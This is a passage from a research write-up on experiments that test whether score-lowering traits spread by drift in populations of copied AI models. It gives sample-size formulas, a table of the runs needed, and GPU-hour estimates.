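Using an artificial deduction is also far easier than finding a real habit that lowers scores by the right amount. To measure a reduction of 0.02 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.005, a developer would need about 80,000 evaluations of models with the habit and another 80,000 of models without it.

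A second version would plant a real habit, for instance by training one model to give a wrong answer to a rare kind of question. This version would also show how often the training between copying steps removes the habit or creates it in other models. Since training might remove the habit from one model just before a count, it would help not to require that every model have it for fixation. *From Bad to Good* counted a mutation as fixed once 95% of the population had it, which would be nineteen models out of twenty.

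### How many runs it takes

For twenty models under the 20% rule, a trait that costs 0.02 standard deviations should take over from one carrier in 3.4% of runs, against 5% for a neutral trait. The number of runs needed to detect a difference between a neutral rate p₀ and a costly trait's rate p₁ is approximately

n = (1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For rates of 5% and 3.4%, n is about 1,300. If the developer measured the neutral rate in separate runs instead of relying on symmetry, each of the two groups would need about 2,500.

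| Carriers at the start | Cost in standard deviations | Takeovers if neutral | Takeovers with the cost | Runs needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 20 | 0.02 | 5% | 3.4% | about 1,300 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.02 | 50% | 40% | about 210 |
| 1 of 20 | 0.1 | 5% | 0.45% | about 110 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.1 | 50% | 13% | 12 |

Starting with half the models as carriers takes far fewer runs than starting with one carrier. If p is the starting share of carriers, weak selection changes the chance of takeover by about Ne · s · p(1 − p), and the standard deviation of a single outcome is √(p(1 − p)). The number of runs needed to detect selection is therefore inversely proportional to p(1 − p). In a population of twenty, p(1 − p) is 0.0475 with one carrier and 0.25 with ten, so starting with ten takes about a fifth as many runs. *Population Bottlenecks Strongly Affect the Evolutionary Dynamics of Antibiotic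 Persistence* used the same starting point in bacteria, mixing evolved strains with their ancestor in equal parts to measure their relative fitness.

Starting with more carriers reduces the computing needed by less than it reduces the number of runs, because each run takes longer. A trait with one carrier usually disappears quickly, so it has either disappeared or taken over after about 14 rounds on average, compared with 48 when half the models start with it. For the less harmful trait, the total is about 18,000 rounds with one carrier and 10,000 with ten.

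The same experiment can distinguish drift from hitchhiking. With ten carriers of a trait that lowers scores by 0.1 standard deviations, the trait should take over the population in 13% of runs if scores differ only by new luck each round, and in about 45% if lasting differences in skill decide which line wins. Fewer than twenty runs would usually be enough to distinguish these two rates. Each run counts as a single observation because its final models share an ancestor.

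Even this would take a lot of compute with language models. Each of Xu and colleagues' eight-model runs on logic puzzles had a training budget of 2,112 GPU-hours. At the same rate per model, a run with twenty models would use 5,280 GPU-hours, and twelve such runs would use about 63,000.

Starting with simulated robots would take less compute. Doulazmi and colleagues trained 32 agents on the human-body task for three billion steps in about 30 hours on two GPUs. With a round every million steps, that is about 100 rounds an hour, so the 10,000 rounds needed to detect a disadvantage of 0.02 standard deviations would take about 100 hours.
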